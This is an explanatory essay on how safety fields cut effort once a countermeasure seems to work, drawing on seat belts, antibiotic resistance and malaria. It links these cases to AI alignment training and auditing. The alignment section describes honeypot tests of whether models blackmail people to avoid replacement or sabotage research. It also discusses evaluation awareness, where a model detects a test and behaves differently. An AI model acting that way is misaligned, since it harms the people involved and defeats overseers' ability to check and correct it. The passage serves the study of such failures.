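# How safety fields declared victory too early, and what this implies for AI alignment methods

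## What it means to declare victory too early

Safety fields are the professions and research areas that try to reduce a known danger. Examples include road safety, infectious disease control, computer security and the part of AI research that deals with harmful behaviour by AI systems. A countermeasure is anything these fields introduce to reduce the danger, such as a device, a drug, a program or a way of training a model. Countermeasures often work, but a recurring problem is that the people in charge then assume a countermeasure is enough because it works, and cut staff, stop checking or accept more danger than before.

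A field declares victory too early when it treats a countermeasure as sufficient before the evidence supports this, and cuts effort or raises exposure as a result. It can do this without an announcement, for example by quietly dropping a budget line.

The phrase was used earlier in management. In *Leading Change*, a Harvard Business Review article first published in 1995, Kotter (2007) lists declaring victory too soon among the common reasons company reforms fail, and writes that the danger comes when performance first improves. A company that stops there wastes its reform, but in safety the same mistake can leave people less protected than they were at the start, because by then they may have given up their other protections.

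### Four conditions

The charge is easy to make in hindsight, since almost any accident follows some decision to spend less on preventing it. To keep the term from covering everything, a case has to meet four conditions:

1. The countermeasure worked, on whatever people measured.
2. The people who controlled money, staff or permission treated it as sufficient.
3. Because of that, they cut effort, monitoring or alternatives, or exposed more people to the hazard.
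4. The hazard persisted or came back, and evidence available at the time could have shown that it would.

Enthusiasm alone doesn't count as declaring victory too early. Researchers and newspapers can spend years calling a problem solved without doing damage, as long as whoever holds the budget keeps paying for the checks.

Alternatives are on the list because the protection they add depends on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten protections that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If all ten fail under the same circumstances, the chance of disaster stays at one in ten. So an organisation that drops an unfashionable second method because the first is doing well may lose far more protection than the second method's record suggests.

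Most of the difficulty comes from two words, "because" and "available". Decisions to cut usually have several motives, and meeting minutes rarely show which mattered most. A practical test for "because" is whether the cut would have gone ahead if nobody had believed in the success.

The word "available" is harder to define. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) examine Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and other disasters. They argue that people knew of the hazards beforehand and that organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons, and so they reject the common picture of disasters as freak accidents. Before the Challenger launch, a few engineers warned repeatedly against flying below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed. Kroll and colleagues use the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" to describe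 how people in such organisations get used to a degraded state because nothing visible has gone wrong yet.

If that is typical, cases will often meet the evidence condition. But these disasters have already been investigated, and a search of the files after an accident will usually turn up a warning somewhere. Nobody searches the files of organisations that received similar warnings and had no accident. A stray memo is therefore not enough, and the evidence has to be strong enough that a careful person weighing it at the time would have kept the protection in place. Kroll and colleagues also hold that interventions can reduce risk but never "solve" it completely, which would make every declaration of victory premature. The four conditions are less strict and allow for a hazard that really does end, as smallpox did.

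An invented case illustrates the evidence condition. A mountain village builds steel barriers above its only road. For ten winters no avalanche reaches the road, and gauges on the slope show the snow holding. The council decides that the barriers are enough, ends the nightly road closures and dismisses the snow patrol. In the eleventh winter an earthquake, on a fault that no geological survey had found, breaks the anchors, and a slide buries two cars. The barriers had worked, the council had treated them as sufficient, and it had raised exposure for that reason. The closures might have saved the people in the cars. But nothing that anyone knew or could have checked pointed to the earthquake, so the decision turned out badly but was not a premature declaration of victory.

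Now suppose there was no earthquake and the anchors had rusted through. If an inspector had reported the rust, the council made the error. It also made the error if nobody reported the rust because the patrol responsible for inspecting the anchors was gone. "Available" evidence therefore has to include whatever the abandoned checks would have revealed. Otherwise an organisation could escape the charge by dismissing the people who would have found the evidence.

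All this fits finished cases best. When a countermeasure is new, as current methods for training AI systems are, nobody yet knows how the hazard will develop. An observer can only look at who treats the method as sufficient, what they have cut because of that, and how good the evidence was when they made the cuts.

### Cases that look similar

Declaring victory too early is different from trusting a countermeasure that never worked. The British businessman James McCormick sold more than 7,000 ADE-651s, handheld wands with a swivelling antenna and no working electronics, to Iraq and other countries as bomb detectors. Researchers who tested the device found it no better than chance at locating explosives, The Intercept (2015) reported, but soldiers and police trusted it anyway. The judge who sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison said the fraud had "promoted a false sense of security",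 according to the BBC's *Fake bomb detector seller James McCormick jailed*. One honest trial is enough to expose a fake detector, but it may not prevent a premature declaration of victory, because a countermeasure that really works will pass and the people who ran the trial may then stop looking.

Other countermeasures still work, but less well than people hoped. The third brake light, mounted high in the middle of a car's rear, cut rear-end collisions by about 35 percent in tests on fleets of taxis and company cars, and the US road safety regulator required it on new cars from the 1986 model year. Kahane and Hertz (1998), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars*, measured its later effect using police crash records from eight states. The reduction was 8.5 percent in 1987 and settled at 4.3 percent from 1989 on, about an eighth of the reduction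 in the fleet tests. One suggested explanation was that drivers got used to the lamps.

But when the regulator issued the rule in 1983, it also published a plan for evaluating the lamps. It kept measuring for more than a decade and so caught the overestimate. The lamps were still worth having, because even at 4.3 percent they would prevent $655 million of property damage a year, for about $206 million in costs.

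Programmes can also shrink or end for reasons unrelated to success. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) describes a programme in Swaziland that was cut from 36 staff to seven because malaria no longer looked like a public health problem. It also describes three programmes that stopped for other reasons. In the Kenyan highlands, spraying cost as much as the district's entire health budget; in Azerbaijan, war interrupted the programme; and in Zanzibar, the donor closed the programme in the belief that it had failed. Malaria came back in all four places.

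A reasonable change of priorities is the hardest case to distinguish from declaring victory too early. A health ministry that moves nurses from a disease with ten cases a year to one with ten thousand may know that the ten could become fifty, and accept that risk for a larger gain elsewhere. This is a change of priorities if the ministry keeps counting cases of the first disease and has decided in advance how many would bring the nurses back. In practice the difference is less clear, because an organisation that has declared victory will tend to say afterwards that it was setting priorities.

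### How a working countermeasure falls short

A countermeasure can do everything its designers promised and still not be enough. People may change their behaviour. A driver who feels safer in a seat belt, for example, may take more risks, which researchers call risk compensation. The hazard may change, as when an antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply (selection for resistance). Effort may stop. At Garki, in northern Nigeria, insecticide spraying and preventive drugs brought malaria under a high level of control, and *Resurgent and delayed malaria* describes how quickly the disease returned to its old level once they ended. Or the test may stop measuring the danger, because a manufacturer who knows exactly where the barrier will hit the car in a crash test can strengthen that spot and leave the rest alone.

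When a safety field withdraws effort, the withdrawal is both the mistake and the cause of the harm. In the other cases, drivers, bacteria and manufacturers adapt whether or not anyone relaxes, and the mistake is to stop looking for that adaptation.

### AI alignment and how its main methods work

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. It takes deliberate work because developers do not write the system's behaviour line by line. To build a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, they first run an enormous body of writing through it and adjust billions of internal numbers until it is good at guessing the next word. At this stage the model can continue a recipe or instructions for poisoning someone, with no reliable tendency towards the one its developers would prefer. Further training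 has to supply that tendency. This becomes more pressing when developers let a model work as an agent, sending emails and running programs by itself instead of only answering questions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on written principles both change the model, so they are countermeasures in the sense above. People use measurements from behavioural tests and automated auditing to judge whether the training worked.

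Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, begins with people comparing answers. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score *r*. In the usual set-up the scores have to fit the raters' choices through this formula, where the left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

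$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either, and if A leads by two points, they choose A about 88 times in 100. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Training normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Dung and Mai point out that the method relies on raters recognising good answers and on the reward model representing their preferences faithfully.

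One way to train a model is to start from a document of written principles. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls its document a constitution and has used some version of this method since 2023. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's method as having the model criticise and revise its own answers according to the principles. A model can also do some or all of the raters' work by judging which of two answers fits the document better.

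The document now enters training in other ways too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence that begins with texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that follow it. Models write these texts, which resemble the ordinary writing from which a language model first learns to predict words. Sample conversations come next. For one set of them, a model invents a user who faces an ethical dilemma, drafts advice, and then rewrites it while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. The last stage is reinforcement learning on a varied set of tasks.

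A behavioural test puts the model in a situation and records what it does. Anthropic illustrates the manual procedure with a test of whether models will blackmail someone to preserve their goals. Researchers devise a scenario in which the model works as "Alex", an email agent at an invented company called Summit Bridge. They write the emails and documents, build the software tools that Alex can use, and plant a honeypot, meaning a tempting chance to misbehave. Then they run the model through the scenario repeatedly, read the transcripts and summarise the results, typically as the share of runs in which the model misbehaved. Blackmail in such a test is an example of agentic misalignment, which is harmful action that a model takes on its own to reach a goal or avoid being replaced. Kutasov and colleagues also use honeypots in which the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

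Building these scenarios by hand is slow, so automated auditing has other models do most of the work. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has since handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, as a leading tool of this kind. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to look for. An auditor model then tests the target model by writing users' messages, inventing tools and making up their results. It can also roll the conversation back to try a different approach. A judge model scores the finished transcript for traits such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy), and researchers read the most worrying transcripts. Petri's first demonstration ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models.

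An auditor that has to invent a whole company sometimes makes it inconsistent, and the target may infer from the flaws that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability to detect tests evaluation awareness, and it matters because a model that detects a test may behave differently in it. Petri's third version has an add-on that runs the target with the same instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts the audit with a public record of a real, harmless coding session, and the auditor takes over partway through and steers the turns that follow.

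## Seat belts and drivers who might take more risks

A seat belt makes a crash less likely to kill the person wearing it, but risk compensation could offset some of that benefit. A belted driver may drive faster or follow the car in front more closely, and the person who dies as a result may be a pedestrian.

The data on seat belts mostly contradict the popular claim that drivers take enough extra risks to cancel out all the safety that belts add. If that claim were true, belts would work exactly as designed but leave the total danger unchanged. There are still good theoretical reasons to expect drivers to offset some of the benefit.

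### Two theories of compensation

In 1966 the US government issued its first car safety rules, which required manufacturers to fit belts and other protective devices. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, gave an economic reason to doubt that the rules would make driving as safe as promised. Driving faster saves time but raises the expected harm, which is the chance of a crash multiplied by the harm a crash does. Because a belt reduces the harm a crash does to the driver, extra speed adds less expected harm than before, and a driver who weighs that harm against the time saved will drive faster. This reasoning doesn't establish how much faster, so the extra speed could cancel a tenth of the added safety, or more than all of it.

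Peltzman tried to measure the amount by estimating what the death rate would have been without the rules and comparing it with the actual one. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls finding that the rules made accidents more common but less harmful, so about as many drivers died. An early critic, Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes the result a little differently, with lives lost outside cars cancelling out those saved inside them.

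Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. But he stands by the theory, says critics dispute only how much drivers respond, and has never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt.

*The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (Wilde, 1982) makes the much stronger claim that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk people are willing to accept. The entry on the theory in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares it to a thermostat. If someone opens a window, the heating runs more until the room is back at the set temperature. Similarly, drivers who notice that they are safer than they need to be will take more risks until they are back at their target level of risk. On this view, seat belts can lower the accident rate only until drivers notice the difference. A lasting reduction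 would require changing the target itself, for example by rewarding accident-free driving.

The evidence in the entry includes German taxis with anti-lock brakes, whose drivers were less careful than the drivers of ordinary taxis and had no fewer accidents. After Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right, serious accidents fell sharply, then returned to their earlier trend once people found that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. These cases are good evidence that drivers adapt, but much weaker evidence that they adapt to every device by exactly enough to cancel its benefit. The theory is also hard to test because nobody can observe the level of risk that people supposedly target. If deaths fall permanently after a belt law, a defender can reply that people's target must have fallen too.

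### What full compensation would require

Seat belts don't protect pedestrians and cyclists, so deaths in these groups are a useful test of whether belts change how people drive. These deaths should rise if belted drivers take more risks, and should not change if they drive as before.

Some arithmetic shows how big the rise would have to be. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, puts the reduction in deaths from wearing a belt at 45 percent, according to Virginia Tech's *If you think seatbelt use inconvenient, consider the inconvenience of being injured* (2013). Suppose belt use rises from 68 percent, the US level in 1996, to the government's later target of 90 percent. If wearers and non-wearers crash equally often, this multiplies occupant deaths by:

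$$\frac{1 - 0.45 \times 0.90}{1 - 0.45 \times 0.68} = \frac{0.595}{0.694} \approx 0.857$$

So occupant deaths fall by about 14 percent. Crashes would have to become about 17 percent more frequent (1/0.857 ≈ 1.17) to cancel this. If pedestrian deaths rise in proportion to crashes, they would also increase by about 17 percent.

That spreads the extra risk over all drivers, but in the example only 22 in 100 start wearing a belt, and the others have no new reason to drive differently. If the new wearers do all the compensating, each would have to crash 1/0.55 times as often as before, or about 80 percent more. It is hard to believe that wearing a belt has that effect on an ordinary commuter.

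Robertson's description of Peltzman's result suggests that riskier driving could also offset the benefit of seat belts by killing more people outside the vehicle, even if occupants remain safer. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) examined a period when about 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 other people died on US roads each year. A 14 percent drop in occupant deaths would save about 5,000 lives a year, so deaths among other people would have to double to cancel it.

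### What happened after belt laws

Britain was an unusually clean case. It made belt-wearing compulsory on 31 January 1983, and use jumped from about 40 percent to 90 percent. By the same arithmetic, crashes would have had to rise by 38 percent to cancel the benefit.

Harvey and Durbin (1986), in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, modelled monthly casualty figures to separate the law's effect from earlier trends. Evans (1991), in *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness*, reports their finding that deaths fell by 18 percent among drivers and 25 percent among front-seat passengers. Deaths rose by 8 percent among pedestrians and 13 percent among cyclists, both of borderline statistical significance, and by 27 percent among rear-seat passengers, whom the law did not cover.

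Harvey and Durbin were reluctant to blame driving for this pattern, even though it resembles compensation. One reason was that serious injuries, which were much more numerous, fell by 0.5 percent among pedestrians and rose by a statistically insignificant 5 percent among cyclists. Evans suspects that some passengers who disliked belts moved to the back seat. In *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year With Seat-Belt Legislation*, the government's own road laboratory credited the law with saving around 500 lives and found no convincing evidence of harm to people outside cars.

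In *Seat belts*, Adams defends the view that belted drivers compensate by taking more risks. He points out that total British road deaths, excluding motorcyclists, did not fall below their 1983 level until 1991. This is evidence against the promise of a large national saving, but weaker evidence about driving, because the total also depends on how much people drove and everything else that changed on the roads over those eight years. Even if belts caused the entire rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, the increases of 8 and 13 percent are far below 38 percent.

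The American evidence is more mixed. Most economists' tests found some offsetting behaviour, but they relied on aggregate data, as Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also found some, but the direct protection from safety devices far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) ran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or none. Garbacz's later papers, however, found that belt use either had no clear relation to deaths or was associated with more deaths, inside cars as well as outside.

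The deaths inside cars suggest a flaw in the method. People are more likely to buckle up where and when driving is dangerous. Because danger increases both belt use and deaths, a simple comparison makes it look as if belts cause deaths. Economists call this problem endogeneity.

Cohen and Einav had belt-use figures for US states from 1983 to 1997, mostly from roadside observers. They first compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between states, such as bad winters. They then used belt laws as instruments, meaning things that change belt use but have no other connection with deaths. States passed their laws at different times, and Cohen and Einav argue that the timing depended on politics, such as what else was on a legislature's agenda. They looked for signs that rising deaths had prompted the laws and found none. If they are right, the changes in belt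 use caused by the laws were not a response to danger.

Their results vary widely by method. The figures below are the percentage change in deaths per mile driven for each 1 percent rise in belt use.

| Method | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison across states | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| Each state compared with itself | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| The same, with belt laws as instruments | −0.13 | −0.04 (not significant) |

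The top row reproduces the earlier findings of compensation, which disappear once the comparison is fairer. The last figure is not significant, but it could still reflect a real effect. For a rise in belt use from 68 to 90 percent, its margin of error runs from an 8 percent fall to a 6 percent rise in deaths outside cars. Cohen and Einav also ran a version that assumes a straight-line relation between belt use and deaths. Its margin is much wider, with an upper limit close to the 17 percent rise that full compensation would need.

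*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced the main results and extended them to 2019. Primary laws let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while secondary laws require another reason for the stop. Primary laws were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths, and the reduction was still present four or more years later. The effect of secondary laws was weaker and depended on the statistical method. The main estimates show no clear change in deaths among people outside cars.

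Some estimates do show more deaths outside cars. When Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, states that moved from a secondary to a primary law had significantly more of these deaths in three of four calculations. In the data up to 1997, the increase was about 14 percent, larger than the decrease inside cars. But only six jurisdictions had made that move by then, and one of them, California, had more people than the other five together. With data up to 2019, the standard method no longer shows a significant increase, although a newer method still gives about 9 percent. In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, primary laws were also associated with about 9 percent more deaths outside cars, which they could not explain. These results could well reflect a small amount of compensation.

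The evidence for Wilde's version is weaker, since it requires occupant deaths to return to their old level, and they did not. His theory could still be right, because these studies count deaths per mile, while the theory concerns risk per hour on the road or per head of population. If belts make people drive more miles, the studies would not capture that effect.

Studies of individual drivers do find compensation. Janssen, in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*, had people who didn't normally wear a belt drive ten kilometres of freeway twice, once with a belt and once without. The ILO Encyclopaedia entry reports that habitual non-wearers who buckled up drove faster and closer to the car in front. An analysis of Formula One, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and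 that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties about the same. That makes sense for racing drivers, who have more to gain from going slightly faster than someone driving to the supermarket does.

### Why belts saved fewer lives than forecast

The federal government expected a rise in seat belt use from 68 to 90 percent to save 5,536 lives a year. Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. The lower figure comes from the model in the table, and the higher one from their linear model, in which each percentage point saves 136 lives, or about 3,000 for 22 points.

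The data don't show whether compensation explains the gap. Crashes would have to rise by 7 percent to shrink the expected saving to 3,000 lives, and by about 12 percent to shrink it to 1,500. In the version that gives 1,500, a 12 percent rise in deaths outside cars is well beyond the margin of error. In the version that gives 3,000, the estimated rise is about 5 percent and very uncertain, so compensation could account for much of the difference.

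Cohen and Einav themselves blame measurement. NHTSA derived its 45 percent figure from belt use among drivers in fatal crashes but applied it to belt use observed at the roadside. Roadside observers mostly count belts in daylight, while the risk of a fatal crash peaks at night. According to Evans, US records from before the belt laws show that 5.6 percent of drivers who died during the day had worn a belt, compared with 3.4 percent of those who died at night. If belt use is lower at night, a forecast based on daytime counts will be too high. Part-time wearers also complicate the counts, because they tend to buckle up on fast roads but not on local errands, where most accidents happen, according to Virginia Tech.

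People who start wearing belts late may also differ from those who start early. Evans combined seven estimates and concluded that unbelted drivers were about 53 percent more likely to crash than belted ones. Careful drivers, who need belts less, buckle up first. Evans therefore calculated that a law raising use from 20 to 40 percent prevents 6.7 percent of deaths among the people it covers, while the simple formula would give almost 9 percent.

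This helps explain why the early laws disappointed, but makes the later shortfall harder to explain. The last people to buckle up should be the riskiest drivers, so persuading them should save more lives than average. Using NHTSA's estimate that belts are 45 percent effective at preventing deaths, Evans's fuller formula predicts that deaths would fall by 17 percent as belt use rose from 68 to 90 percent, compared with 14 percent under the simple formula. Cohen and Einav checked whether increases in belt use saved more lives when use was already high, and found no sign that they did. Perhaps reluctant wearers buckle up at busy junctions in daylight but not on the way home from a bar, though this is a guess.

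Evans also plausibly explains why the compensation story became popular. Advocates of belt laws had promised very large reductions in deaths. A 7 percent fall is hard to see in one state's figures, because US road deaths are typically 50 percent higher in July and August than in January and February. When the promised drop didn't appear, people looked for a reason, and the idea that belted drivers had become more reckless appealed to them.

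### Whether anyone relaxed

Under the four conditions for declaring victory too early, seat belts are mainly a case of overestimated success, like the third brake light. Belts did cut deaths, but the federal government did not treat the early laws as sufficient. In 1997 it set targets of 85 percent belt use by 2000 and 90 percent by 2005. It missed the first target and kept encouraging states to pass stronger laws. Between 1998 and 2019, 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement.

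Massachusetts, Nebraska, North Dakota and Oregon repealed their seat belt laws in the late 1980s and later reinstated them. Cohen and Einav found that belt use dropped drastically in between. But opponents mainly objected to the laws over individual rights and discriminatory policing, and did not argue that the danger had passed.

Even if drivers did not respond to safer cars by taking more risks, governments may have done so by raising speed limits. Many states raised theirs to 70 miles per hour or more, and in Cohen and Einav's data such limits were associated with about 9 percent more deaths inside cars and 19 percent more outside them. The crash data can't be used to determine whether legislators raised the limits because cars had become safer. If they did, a company might similarly give an AI system wider permissions because its training seems to have worked.

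The success of seat belts may also have drawn attention away from people they don't protect. Recent US figures give some reason to suspect this. Pedestrian deaths reached a 40-year high in 2022 (Carrier Management, 2025) and have since fallen. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Governors Highway Safety Association [GHSA], 2026) projects 6,732 for 2025, which is 7 percent fewer than the year before but 5 percent more than before the pandemic. *Pedestrian Fatalities Drop Again, But More Needs To Be Done* (Kuntzman, 2026) puts the increase since 2015 at 22.5 percent. Deaths among all road users rose by only 3 percent over that decade, and pedestrians and cyclists made up 21 percent of the dead in 2025 (TRIP, *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis*, 2026). *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that cyclist deaths that year were the highest in 40 years.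 Yet in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, NHTSA announced the second-lowest overall fatality rate in US history for the first half of 2026.

Belts are a poor explanation for these deaths. Belt use rose sharply between 1983 and 1997, while deaths outside cars fell per mile driven. The recent increase came much later, and GHSA associates the pandemic period with changed traffic patterns and less enforcement. To count this as declaring victory too early, we would need evidence beyond the death figures that officials cut enforcement or neglected street design because they thought safer cars had dealt with the problem.

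## Antibiotics and the growth of resistant bacteria

Drivers who started wearing seat belts changed how they drove only a little, if at all. Antibiotics have a larger effect on bacteria, because resistant bacteria are more likely to survive each round of treatment, and enough rounds can make the drug useless. Doctors had seen this happen with earlier drugs before penicillin reached ordinary patients, so the history of antibiotics shows how a field behaves when it has had plenty of warning.

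### How treatment selects for resistance

A bacterium copies its DNA each time it divides, and occasionally a copying error makes the new cell harder for a drug to kill. The cell may, for example, produce an enzyme that breaks the drug down. Without the drug, the enzyme doesn't help and such cells stay rare. Once a patient takes the drug, the susceptible bacteria die and the few resistant ones keep dividing, with less competition for food and space. If they then infect someone else, that person starts with a mostly resistant infection. This process, called selection for resistance, works even if no individual bacterium changes, which is why some people ask whether training could similarly select for hidden faults in AI models.

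Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to their neighbours, even those of other species, on small loops of DNA called plasmids. *The Silent Pandemic* (Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini, 2026) traces the discovery of this transfer to Japan in the early 1960s. Every year since 1957, doctors there had been finding more dysentery bacteria resistant to several drugs.

An invented example shows how selection affects the numbers that a health ministry might watch. Of a million infections, 100 are resistant. In each cycle, treatment halves the number of susceptible infections, while the resistant ones grow by 20 percent. After *n* cycles the total is:

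$$N_n = 999{,}900 \times 0.5^n + 100 \times 1.2^n$$

| Cycle | Susceptible | Resistant | Total | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 62,494 | 207 | 62,701 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 3,906 | 430 | 4,336 | 10% |
| 12 | 244 | 892 | 1,136 | 79% |
| 16 | 15 | 1,849 | 1,864 | 99% |
| 20 | 1 | 3,834 | 3,835 | almost 100% |

Total infections are lowest at cycle 12, when they have fallen by 99.9 percent. They fall as long as the drug removes more susceptible infections than the resistant ones add, and start rising once resistant infections outnumber susceptible ones by more than 2.5 to 1. A ministry that counts only infections would report its best result at cycle 12, when the drug no longer works for nearly four in five patients. By cycle 20, infections have more than tripled from their low, and the drug has almost no effect.

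The ministry could have detected the resistance earlier by testing samples at cycle 8, when one in ten would have been resistant. The slowing decline in the total was also a hint, since the total halves in the first cycle but falls by only 8 percent in the twelfth. Real epidemics are messier, partly because doctors switch drugs when one stops working, but the total can still look best just when the drug is failing.

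### The early warnings

Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore saw gonorrhoea resist sulfonamides, the main antibacterial drugs before penicillin, as early as 1937. By 1944 the treatment failed in more than 30 percent of cases, and doctors reporting this wanted the drugs sold only on prescription. Researchers found resistance to penicillin before the drug was available to patients. In 1940 the biochemists Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain described a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* with an enzyme that destroys penicillin. Two years later Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon, in Boston, found hospital patients with resistant staphylococci, bacteria that commonly infect wounds. They also bred resistant staphylococci in the laboratory by exposing successive generations to weak doses of penicillin.

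Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, gave the best-known warning about resistance. *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting* (Giamarellou, Galani and colleagues, 2023) quotes him telling the New York Times in June 1945 that someone who plays thoughtlessly with penicillin is morally responsible if another person dies of a resistant infection. In his Nobel lecture later that year, he said that people might one day buy penicillin in a shop and take too little, so that the microbes in their bodies would survive and become resistant.

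Resistance soon spread in hospitals, where doctors chose the dose. Mary Barber, a bacteriologist at Hammersmith Hospital in London, found very few penicillin-resistant staphylococci in samples from before 1944. Orsini and colleagues report that the resistant share then rose from 12.5 percent to 38 percent between April 1946 and June 1947, and that Barber put it at 59 percent in 1948. These figures come from a single hospital, where Barber thought a few resistant strains were spreading from patient to patient. The following year, at St Thomas' Hospital, she found that nurses who started work on the wards soon carried resistant bacteria in their noses. So the problem was partly hygiene, which Fleming's warning about small doses did not cover.

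### Who declared victory

The most famous declaration of victory over infectious disease is a legend. Writers have long quoted William Stewart, the US Surgeon General from 1965 to 1969, as saying that it was time to "close the book on infectious diseases" and declare the war against pestilence won. A leading medical journal repeated the line in its 2008 obituary of him. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake (2013), in *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, searched newspapers, medical literature and congressional records and found no source for it. Stewart could not recall making the remark when the historian of the Public Health Service asked him about it.

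They did find how the story grew. In May 1989 scientists met in Washington to discuss emerging viruses, and the New York Times reported that someone there had cited a 1969 speech by Stewart as an example of complacency. Later that month Newsday put the famous words in quotation marks and reported that Stewart had said them to Congress. Stewart had not attended the 1989 meeting, and no record of such testimony exists. One of the meeting's organisers later gave a source in a book chapter, but it was a personal communication from someone who had not heard the speech. That person was relying on people who remembered Stewart giving it at the opening of a building at Johns Hopkins University.

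In a bestselling 1994 book, the Newsday writer again changed the occasion of the remark, this time to a 1967 meeting of state health officers. The text of Stewart's speech at that meeting survives, and he said nearly the opposite: "Warning flags are still flying in the communicable disease field." He added that new duties must not make health officers lose sight of their traditional ones.

The Johns Hopkins archive had no speech from 1969, but it had one that Stewart gave on 18 September 1968 at the dedication of a public health building. Stewart called the fight against infections a success story and said that the use of microbiology had almost caught up with what the public needed. Stewart thought future work would have to deal with diseases that have many causes. But Stewart also named remaining gaps and said that "maintenance of a vigilant effort will always be required". A listener could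 easily have remembered only the claim of success.

Spellberg and Taylor-Blake think it was rational to shift attention to chronic diseases, which had become the main causes of death. Stewart's two speeches support that reading, because he called for continued vigilance as well as new priorities. The speeches don't show whether the government then paid for enough vigilance.

Some people did believe, however, that medicine had beaten infections, and Spellberg and Taylor-Blake list examples from 1948 to the mid-1980s. The Australian virologist and Nobel laureate Macfarlane Burnet wrote in a 1962 textbook that infectious disease had virtually disappeared as a significant factor in social life. In 1978, the American physician Robert Petersdorf saw no need for 309 more infectious disease specialists unless they were going to spend their time culturing each other. Petersdorf's remark comes closer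 to a decision to cut effort than Burnet's opinion about history, because it concerned how many doctors to train.

Hospitals provide a better case. Barber complained in 1948 that many people saw penicillin as a kind of charm, and that doctors were using it too widely, especially to prevent infections. She later said that hospitals had also become careless about antiseptic precautions. In 1959 she wrote that a ward would readily take strict precautions after a severe outbreak, but that at other times people forgot about an enemy they could not see.

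If Barber was right, these hospitals met all four conditions for declaring victory too early. Penicillin worked, and doctors treated it as sufficient. They neglected the older protection, hygiene, while prescribing more penicillin. Barber's figures showed that resistance was rising. The main weakness is that the evidence on hygiene is Barber's judgement, and she was campaigning against overuse. Nobody seems to have measured how carefully staff washed their hands before and after penicillin arrived.

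The World Health Organization (WHO) also had a chance to act in 1959, when it held a meeting on resistance. The experts could not agree on how to define "resistance", and WHO did not take on coordinating surveillance. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this may have been partly because people trusted researchers and drug companies too much. If so, WHO's inaction is another example of the same error, but the disagreement over the definition may explain it just as well.

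### Research money and new drugs

The usual evidence that complacency reduced research funding is a claim in a 1991 Business Week article, which Spellberg and Taylor-Blake quote. According to the article, the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States, more than doubled between 1970 and 1975, but its funding for infectious disease research grew by only 20 percent. If so, the share of the budget spent on infectious disease research fell by more than 40 percent. Consumer prices rose by nearly 40 percent over those years, so the infectious disease funding also bought less in 1975 than in 1970.

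Business Week presented these figures as a consequence of a declaration that Stewart never made. Funding might well have shifted even if nobody had believed that infections were beaten, because cancer and heart disease were killing far more Americans. The scientists at the 1989 conference did say that complacency had reduced the number of researchers in their field. They were well placed to know, but they also had an interest in more funding.

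Commercial reasons explain more about drug development, at least in recent decades. Patients usually take an antibiotic for days or weeks, while someone with high blood pressure may take pills for life. Doctors also try to keep a good new antibiotic in reserve to slow resistance, so its maker sells little of it. Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic, plazomicin, in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the next year.

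Nature (2025) reports that large drug companies have been leaving the field. This has happened during years of public alarm about resistance, so their managers probably did not think the bacteria were beaten. Optimism may have mattered more in the 1960s and 1970s, but the funding figures above cover public research and do not show what companies were thinking.

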